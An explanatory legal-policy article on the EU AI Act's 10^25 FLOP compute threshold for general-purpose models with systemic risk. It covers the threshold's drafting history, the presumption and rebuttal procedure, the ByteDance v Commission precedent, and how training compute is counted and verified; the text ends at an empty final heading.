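# Delegated acts and the adjustable compute threshold in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules

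## What the systemic-risk tier is and how 10^25 entered the law

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, sorts these systems into four levels of risk, from practices the Act bans to uses it barely regulates. Chapter V instead covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. The usual example is GPT-4, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT.

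Chapter V sorts models into two tiers that are separate from the Act's four risk levels, so a "high-risk" hiring tool can run on a lower-tier model. The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk", and models usually enter it because of the amount of compute used to train them. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong there once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Parliament and the Council agreed on that threshold in December 2023, and in the same article they directed the Commission to change it as the technology advances.

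### The two tiers

The Act places basic duties on every provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the upper tier. The lower tier begins at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, a hundredth of the upper figure, according to the Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

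For the upper tier, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
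- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission's questions and answers, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. One example is a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. The Act's test for the tier also refers to the most advanced models, defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in them. Most disputes over the compute threshold arise because this definition shifts whenever someone releases a better model, while the threshold stays the same until someone amends it.

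The tier's importance depends on how one rates the basic duties. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the minimum standards "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) and wanted cybersecurity and adversarial testing for all models. He also cited an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that compliance would add up to roughly 1% of total development costs even for models one order of magnitude below the threshold.

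### What 10^25 measures

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, an integer multiplied by a power of a fixed base. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step with such numbers, for example multiplying two of them. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, as the computer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal values, and training compute is the total. An annex to the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 sets out what counts toward that total.

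The unit invites a mistake, because engineers also write FLOPS for operations *per second*, a measure of speed. The AI company Nyonic (2023) made it in its statement on an early draft, and Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported the final threshold as "10 yottaflops" and described it as a measure of computing speed. The Act counts the total, however fast or slow the machines. Take a chip that carries out 10^15 operations a second. Alone, at full speed, it would need 10^10 seconds to reach the threshold, a little over 300 years. Ten thousand such chips running at 40% of their full speed would need

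10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. A smaller cluster gets there too, only later, and its model falls under the same presumption.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) roughly equated 10^25 FLOP with a training run costing about $10 million, and 10^26 with one costing about $100 million. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, whose models were likely to fall within the tier.

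### Who does what, and since when

The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, legislate together on a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. They settle their differences in "trilogues", negotiations that include the Commission. Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, traces that arrangement to a Spanish proposal of 7 November 2023, which would have given the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, does the daily work. It has no separate legal standing, so its formal decisions are the Commission's.

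The duties for both tiers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

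### How the number arose

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council added rules for general-purpose *systems* that might be used for high-risk purposes, but left the details to the Commission.

Parliament went further in its position of 14 June 2023, writing duties for "foundation models" (which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models) directly into the legal text. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT didn't break the AI Act* describes this as already a tiered regime, but the extra duties applied to models that generate content, regardless of size. Parliament's text mentioned computing power as something to disclose, asking providers to describe their training resources, "including computing power required, training time". RCG, a think tank, quoted this line in its *Position Paper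 AI Act Trilogue* and saw it as the basis for a compute threshold, because it considered compute easy to measure and monitor.

The threshold came from the Council's side of the negotiations. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. The best guides to what happened are two of its notes to the member states' ambassadors, dated 17 October and 28 November 2023 and both headed *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

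In October the Presidency proposed basic duties for all foundation models, more for "very capable" ones, and a further set for general-purpose systems used at scale. By "very capable" it meant models that could do more than the best existing ones, in ways that researchers might not yet fully grasp. The Presidency wrote that nobody had tools to predict or measure such capabilities, so researchers had turned to proxies, including training compute. It gave no figure for the threshold but suggested using the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the rule would cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force. It admitted that the proxy rested on very recent research and on calculations "based solely on large language models". Because models were becoming more efficient, it wanted the Commission to update the threshold after consulting experts.

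That note already contains most of the current mechanism. A provider whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the AI Office and could argue that the model did not belong in the tier. In exceptional cases, the Office could add a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from scientists. The Presidency also suggested other criteria, including the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model.

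In an October 2023 paper, Google (2023) called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable and proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models instead. Even so, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, Parliament gave up its uniform rules after the trilogue of 24 October, and a tiered approach briefly seemed within reach.

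The talks deadlocked on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, according to Bareis (2023), who was writing from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology while the talks were still going on. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. After they agreed on this position, the EU institutions still had to find a compromise on how to regulate the most powerful models, according to Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December 'trilogue'*. Companies were also divided. The French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the compliance burden, while an association of small and medium-sized European firms asked for requirements on the big models, according to a survey of positions by Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models. The Commission circulated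 its own two-tier compromise on 19 November.

Of the two notes, the one of 28 November is the first to contain a figure. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP (written "10~26" in the draft), ten times today's threshold. A second presumption covered models available to at least 10 000 registered business users in the Union. The Presidency's covering note does not explain the choice of 10^26. The drafters may have taken it from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which used the same figure for its reporting duty, but the note does not mention the order. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach when the ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

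By 6 December the compute threshold was 10^25, as given in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the text under discussion when the final trilogue opened. The article no longer included the business-user presumption. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which summarises press reports from 7 December, lists business users among the criteria in a new annex for designating individual models.

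| Text | Compute figure | User figure | How the Commission changes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency note, 17 October 2023 | None | 10 000 business users or 45 million end users, for a separate tier of systems | Updates when needed, with implementing acts setting out the measuring tools |
| Presidency note, 28 November 2023 | 10^26 | 10 000 business users | Implementing acts |
| Compromise proposal, 6 December 2023 | 10^25 | None in the article | Delegated acts ("is empowered to adopt") |
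| Article 51 as in force | 10^25 | None in the article | Delegated acts ("shall adopt … when necessary") |

The drafts do not show who asked for the lower number. The heading of the 6 December compromise text says its changes are marked against "Commission compromise proposal v2", which suggests that the Commission was the drafter. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, also traces the final rules to proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency. But drafters often write down what others have negotiated, and neither the heading nor the article identifies the institution that wanted 10^25. The article also gives no justification for the figure.

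One change between the two drafts may help explain the tenfold reduction in the threshold. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols. The 6 December draft limited that duty to the upper tier and added a duty of adversarial testing there. The negotiators had reduced the obligations on ordinary models and lowered the threshold so that more models would face the stricter rules. This looks like a trade between Parliament and the reluctant governments, but that is an inference from the sequence of drafts, none of which describes such a bargain.

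Lowering the threshold also changed its purpose. In October, the threshold was intended for models that did not exist yet, and setting it at 10^26 would probably have left the tier empty at first. A threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4, which was nine months old. At a press briefing on 11 December, after the deal, Commission officials described 10^25 as an "initial threshold" meant to capture the frontier models of the day, according to a TechCrunch report, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* (2023). They expected to combine it later with other benchmarks.

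The same officials told reporters that the lawmakers had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would be covered. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, on the same briefing, complained that it was "completely unclear" whom the strict rules were for. Outsiders had to guess because OpenAI and Google did not disclose their training figures. Hacker, relying on The Future Society's study, believed that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini "and perhaps one or two other models" exceeded the threshold. He thought it was too high and wanted 10^24, which he estimated would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. On 10 December, two days after the political agreement and long before the Act was in force, he asked the Commission to make the change by delegated act.

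Clark expected the opposite problem, that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than its lawmakers had foreseen. He argued in March 2024 that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and he guessed that Mistral's newest model was among those above the line. The two men's views conflict less than they seem to, because both were working from estimates, three months apart, while training budgets were growing fast. In *On openness copyright EU AI Act final version appears to include promising* (2023), Creative Commons criticized the measure itself as "an arbitrary technical threshold" with at best a limited relation to real-world impact, but was reassured by the prospect of updates.

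The Council and Parliament had also disagreed about how such updates would be made. The Council preferred implementing acts, which are measures for applying a law uniformly, because they give member states more say, a reason the Presidency gave openly in its November note. Parliament wanted delegated acts, which let the Commission amend parts of the law. The Presidency warned the ambassadors that it would have to accept delegated acts in some cases, and Parliament's preference prevailed on the threshold. The negotiators kept a number in the law. Stanford CRFM had suggested a more radical course on 1 December, which was to leave the threshold out of the law, tie the tier to demonstrated impact on society, and let the AI Office set the threshold and change it quickly.

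The wording on amending the threshold became stronger after the deal. In the 6 December text, the Commission "is empowered" to amend it, while a later draft, Algolia's *Article 52a*, uses "shall adopt". The later draft also moves the power to designate single models from the AI Office to the Commission. Both changes remain in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The 10^25 figure also remains, because the Digital Omnibus, the amending law of that summer, did not change it. Article 51(3) now obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The plural is odd because the article contains only one number, but it seems to be left over from the November draft, which had two.

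Article 51 contains three mechanisms. The first, which Parliament and the Council wrote into the law themselves, is that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its provider may contest the result. The second allows the Commission to change the threshold for all models through a delegated act. The third allows the Commission to designate an individual model as belonging to the upper tier, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

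## The presumption of high-impact capabilities and its rebuttal

A model that crosses the compute threshold enters the upper tier without any decision by the Commission. The chain runs through Articles 51 and 52:

1. A provider trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
2. From that fact alone, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities (Article 51(2)).
3. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the tier with systemic risk (Article 51(1)(a)). This happens by operation of law, so the extra duties begin without a letter from Brussels.
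4. The provider notifies the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met" (Article 52(1)).
5. With the notification, the provider may file "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk (Article 52(2)).
6. The Commission accepts the arguments or rejects them (Article 52(3)). After a rejection the model stays in the tier.

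The presumption spares the Commission the difficult task of testing each model above the compute threshold to prove that it matches the most advanced ones. Instead, the provider has to show that its model does not. A model below the threshold can also meet Article 51(1)(a) if tests show that it is capable enough, and the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 52* mentions high-impact capabilities alongside the compute threshold as a trigger for notification. But Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets no test score equivalent to the 10^25 figure for compute. In practice, the compute threshold determines which models are covered, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

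The two-week notification period can begin before the model exists, because companies allocate compute long in advance and can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. This explanation comes from a recital in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The notification must contain the information that shows the condition is met, such as an estimate of the compute, and the provider sends it through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents. A provider gains little by not notifying, since Article 52(1), reproduced in RGPD's *Article 52*, allows the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk once it learns of the failure to notify.

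### A fixed number and a moving definition

Article 3(64) measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so an unchanged model can drop out of the definition when a competitor releases a better one. The 10^25 figure does not depend on competitors' models.

The compute threshold can include models that lack high-impact capabilities and miss models that have them, and by 2025 it had done both. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers had probably trained large numbers of models with more compute than the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach frontier capabilities with less. The rebuttal procedure applies only to models above the threshold. GPT-4 exceeded the threshold when it was among the best models in the world. A new model with the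 same compute and abilities would still exceed it today, but would be years behind the best models.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a "moving target problem" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, in which once-leading models lose their classification although their risks and uses have not changed, and nobody can say which models count as the most advanced when progress stalls. The first complaint fits the definition better than the procedure. Under Article 52, a provider presents its arguments against classification with its notification, and the separate reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. If a model was at the frontier when its provider notified it and has since fallen behind, the article provides no express way to remove the classification.

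### What the provider has to disprove

The presumption in Article 51(2) concerns high-impact capabilities, but the provider's arguments under Article 52(2) concern systemic risk, and Article 3(65) requires more than such capabilities for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, through its reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms that build on the model. The recital goes straight from the threshold to a presumption of systemic risk, as does the fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

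Hacker and colleagues hold that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the systemic-risk tier but not sufficient, because a model must also meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). They concede that Article 51(1), with its "any of the following conditions", seems at first to make capabilities enough. On that reading, however, every model among the most advanced would count as a systemic risk, even one that poses none because, for example, its guardrails are near-perfect.

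The opening of Article 52(2) supports the view that providers may argue something other than a lack of high-impact capabilities. It concerns the provider of a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. If a lack of capabilities were the only permissible argument, providers would have to prove that a model which meets the condition does not meet it.

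On the narrower reading, the only question is whether the model has high-impact capabilities. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields, summarises the Commission's guidelines as allowing a provider to contest the classification by demonstrating that its model does not have such capabilities. On this reading, "meets the condition" is shorthand for crossing the threshold. The duty to notify early fits this reading, because a company halfway through a training run knows its compute but can only guess at what the model will be able to do.

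A practical argument also supports the narrower reading. Article 55 requires providers in the tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If good guardrails were a ground for leaving the tier, a provider could build them, leave, and then have no duty to maintain them.

The Commission has not fully settled whether a provider can rebut the presumption on grounds other than capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines allows a provider to argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, or that the model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons". The passage then discusses the lack of high-impact capabilities and of the risks that come with them, but gives no example of another reason. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

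The wording of Article 52(2) supports Hacker and colleagues' position, but guardrails are a poor example of it. A stronger example would be a model that matches the leading models in mathematics and translation, but whose developer excluded biology, chemistry and computer security from the training data. Its harmlessness would come from the model itself, which is what the recital requires with the phrase "specific characteristics", and the developer could not remove it as quickly as a filter.

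The dispute hardly matters for a model that is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot present it and would not be classified as having systemic risk under either reading. The broader reading would help only the providers of frontier models.

It is not obvious how "specific" a risk has to be. Older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation, so if the whole category of risk had to be new, hardly any risk would qualify. If it were enough that the most advanced models also have the capability, ordinary text generation would count. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that under the Act as written, a risk is systemic if its probability and severity together are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. On that view,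 comparisons with older models are useful evidence for a provider, as are comparisons with the most advanced ones.

### A model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that trails the leaders

Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, and the result is well behind the leading models. If the run takes 90 days at a steady pace, the model crosses the threshold on day 30. The company's two weeks to notify began when it committed the chips to the run, because it knew the total then, so it cannot wait until day 44.

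This timing weakens the rebuttal because the provider submits its arguments with the notification, before there is a model to test. It could file scores from its previous model and from smaller models in the same family, along with a projection of what the extra compute will add. But it would then be predicting that its expensive new model will fall short of expectations, which is hard to prove and awkward to tell investors. Article 52 contains no rule on whether the provider may add test results later.

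The company could submit much stronger evidence once its model was finished. The main evidence would be a comparison of its benchmark results with those of the leading models, because Article 51(1)(a) names benchmarks and indicators among the means of evaluation. All the models would have to be tested with the same tools and the same time per task. A provider can easily lower its model's scores by testing it badly, so results from independent evaluators would be more convincing than its own.

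The company should then test for the dangers that the tier exists to control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code through which providers can show compliance, specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If the model helps an attacker no more than weaker models do, that supports the claim that it poses no risk specific to high-impact capabilities. An explanation of where the compute went, for instance into poor training data or into video, proves nothing alone but makes the low scores believable.

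The Act sets no figure for how far a model must trail the most advanced models to rebut the presumption. The phrase "match or exceed" suggests that any clear gap would be enough, but a model can trail in general knowledge and still lead at finding flaws in software. Neither Article 3(64) nor Article 51 contains a method for combining such strengths and weaknesses into an overall assessment. Given the purpose of the systemic-risk tier, a lead in a dangerous field ought to count for more than a lag everywhere else.

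While the Commission decides, the provider must meet all four upper-tier duties as well as the basic ones. This follows from the dates in the European Commission's answers. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the upper-tier duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. For example, if a model meets the threshold on 1 March and the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 September, the provider was still bound by the duties for those six months. A provider that postpones safety testing because it expects to succeed is therefore taking a risk even if it does succeed.

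Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission, so the provider may have done much of the costly work before it receives a decision. If the rebuttal succeeds, the provider is relieved of the continuing duties. If the model is open-source, the provider can also regain the exemption from the documentation duties, which is not available in the upper tier. The other basic duties remain, because 3 × 10^25 is 300 times the lower tier's threshold of 10^23.

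### How strong the arguments must be: ByteDance v Commission

The closest precedent comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. In ByteDance v Commission (T-1077/23), a case brought by TikTok's owner, the EU General Court had to decide how much a company must show to rebut a legal presumption based on numerical thresholds (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2024).

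The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds set thresholds for size and users. The user thresholds are 45 million end users a month and 10 000 business users a year in the EU, the same figures as in the Spanish Presidency's first outline of the AI Act's rules in October 2023. ByteDance's TikTok had 125 million end users in 2022. ByteDance accepted before the court that it exceeded the thresholds but argued that it was still not a gatekeeper. The Commission had rejected its arguments in September 2023, two months after ByteDance filed them, and the court upheld that decision.

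The judges held that a company may use arguments it cannot express in figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumption. They reasoned that a narrower rule would have made one of the presumptions impossible to rebut. But the burden lies with the company, and the judges derived a high standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA. The company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question. Raising doubts is not enough, but the DMA does not require conclusive proof.

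The court also held that ByteDance's low EU turnover could be relevant despite its high global market value, and that the Commission was wrong to call it irrelevant, according to *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the case. The mistake did not help ByteDance, because it had brought no evidence that it was unable to use its global wealth in Europe. An AI provider would have the same problem if it only pointed out that half its compute went into video. It would have to show that the model therefore lacks high-impact capabilities. The court also refused to consider arguments that a company had not first put to the Commission, so a provider that leaves arguments out of its notification may be unable to use them in court.

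Some companies have succeeded in rebuttal despite the high standard. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser outright in 2023, Wolters Kluwer reports, and after fuller investigations it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services.

ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the judges to dismiss the appeal, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases.

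The wording of Article 52(2) evidently draws on the DMA, because "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally" appear in both laws. Many of the surrounding rules are different.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Turnover or market value, and user numbers | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Source of the exception | Circumstances in which the service operates | Specific characteristics of the model |
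| "Manifestly" in the text | Yes | No |
| Second stage | Market investigation | None |
| Deadline for the Commission's first answer | 45 working days | None |
| Special duties during the review | None before designation | All upper-tier duties |

Without the word "manifestly", the high standard loses half of its textual basis, and an AI provider can fairly argue that a lower one applies. But the provider also has more to prove. ByteDance only had to cast enough doubt on the presumption to obtain a market investigation, where it could have made its full case. Its lawyers stressed this difference between rebutting the presumption and rebutting the designation itself at the appeal hearing. An AI provider gets no such second stage, so it has to demonstrate in its first submission that the model presents no systemic risk.

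The comparison is weakest in how each law's number supports its conclusion. A platform with 125 million users is very likely an important gateway to customers, almost by virtue of that number alone. Compute is a less direct proxy for capabilities, and a fixed amount of it becomes a worse proxy as the best models improve. The word "exceptionally" made sense when the threshold covered GPT-4 and perhaps a few rivals. If most models above 10^25 FLOP now trail the leaders, requiring each provider to prove that its model is an exception would keep many models in the tier that don't meet Article 3(64)'s definition of high-impact capabilities. A court would have good reason to require less of those providers than the General Court required of ByteDance.

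## How training compute is counted

A provider has to work out for itself whether its model is above the threshold. Every reported total is an estimate, because no meter in a data centre gives the exact number of operations in a training run. The total also depends partly on which work the provider treats as training. Article 51(2) refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111 adds that this includes methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning (a later and usually much shorter run on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

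The European Commission explained in detail how to count training compute in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cover the subject at greater length in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They differ from the Commission on several points that can determine a model's tier.

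### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method starts from the model's design. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the internal values that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so each token costs roughly six operations per parameter:

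training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

or almost four times the threshold. The shortcut leaves out most of the cost of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues put the total at 4.06 × 10^25 with that cost included, a difference of about 6%. It is so small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. A developer that trained mainly on very long documents would need the full calculation.

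The formula also assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Using the full trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

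The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If the run took 70 days at 40% utilisation (both figures are assumptions for illustration), the result is

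16,384 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 30% utilisation the total would be 2.9 × 10^25 operations, so an error in the assumed utilisation causes a proportional error in the total. The peak speed also has to be the one for the number format used in training, because a chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

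Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). In an annex, they recommend the harmonic mean instead, but when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by less than 2%.

The Commission did not adopt this proposal. A provider may use any method, as long as it believes the true figure is within 30% of the estimate it reports, and it must document its assumptions. This margin is wide enough that a provider reporting 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. The annex contains no rule for estimates whose margin of error includes the threshold.

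### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower default, counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. When it is unclear whether a technique counts, they include its computation if it either updates those parameters itself or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

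The second question matters for models that learn from their own output. AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search counts under the study's rule because the positions it produced were useful mainly to AlphaGo Zero at that point in its training.

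| Work | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if only people learned from them | Do not count |
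| Training a larger "teacher" model for the new model to imitate | Does not count | Does not count, but running the teacher does |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Training compute of all of them | Training compute of the largest |

The Commission also excludes compute used for evaluations, adversarial testing and training auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. It exempts failed experiments, but if a developer abandons a run and carries its parameters over into the final model, that run's compute would count under the general rule.

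The gap is widest for models built out of other models. In the study's example, a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25 FLOP, while the total under the Commission's rule is 10^26. They admit that a developer could use their approach to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The Commission's treatment of teacher models leaves a different loophole, because a small model can gain much of the ability of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP without any of that compute counting toward its own total.

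To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They also show that a model can improve with almost no increase in its compute total. The Allen Institute for AI tuned its Tülu 405B model on examples of better and worse answers, which took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The model's average test score rose modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but no counting rule would make the added compute noticeable in the total.

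A model's training compute total can also grow after release. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life and expects the provider to keep tracking its training compute, so later updates could push it over the threshold. A provider might object that the recital covers only work "prior to deployment".

### One model on both sides of the line

Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold.

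Half a trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The developer produced them with an in-house model of 400 billion parameters, which generated 2 trillion tokens, and kept the best quarter. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since nothing has to be adjusted afterwards:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
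| Leave out the generation of data | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Count only the samples the developer kept | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Count all samples, including discarded ones | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate data, which puts the model above the threshold, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The study's approach would exclude that compute because other developers could reuse the data, and the model would stay below the threshold. For this model, no longer counting data generation would have the same effect as raising the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25.

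The developer can also get back under the threshold by publishing the synthetic data. The Commission then no longer counts the compute that produced it, and the total falls back to 9.0 × 10^24, although the model is exactly as capable as before. The Commission exempts this compute because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data. But Erben and colleagues warn that each definition rewards designs that comply on paper and defeat its purpose, and publishing data to lower the count is a plausible example.

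All three totals lie within 30% of one another. The provider still can't choose whichever it prefers, because the margin covers uncertainty in an estimate, not work that the provider knowingly leaves out. An outsider would find it hard to tell estimation error from a knowing omission.

### Checking a provider's figure

A provider can evade the threshold by reporting too little compute or by not reporting a run at all. Erben and colleagues suggest that the AI Office check for under-reporting by comparing the two kinds of estimate, and perhaps a third based on electricity use, since the Act already requires providers to document energy consumption. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check would catch only severe under-reporting and could not determine whether the model in the example used 9.0 × 10^24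 or 10.6 × 10^24 operations.

Cloud companies could provide more information, because they hold billing and activity data on the computers they rent out. But around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a provider could split a training run between several clouds, and some AI developers belong to the same company as their cloud supplier. According to the study, it is doubtful that EU law gives regulators access to such data, but providers could volunteer it as proof of compliance.

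To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues consider identity checks on large cloud customers, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, and a register of big computing clusters. They also consider relying on whistleblowers, whom the Act already protects under Article 87. Unusually high benchmark scores for a model's declared compute could justify an inquiry, but they wouldn't prove that the developer had hidden compute, because a more efficient training method produces the same pattern. Erben and colleagues concede that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. For now the threshold depends heavily on providers reporting honestly, which requires them to know what to count.

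### Two further compute figures

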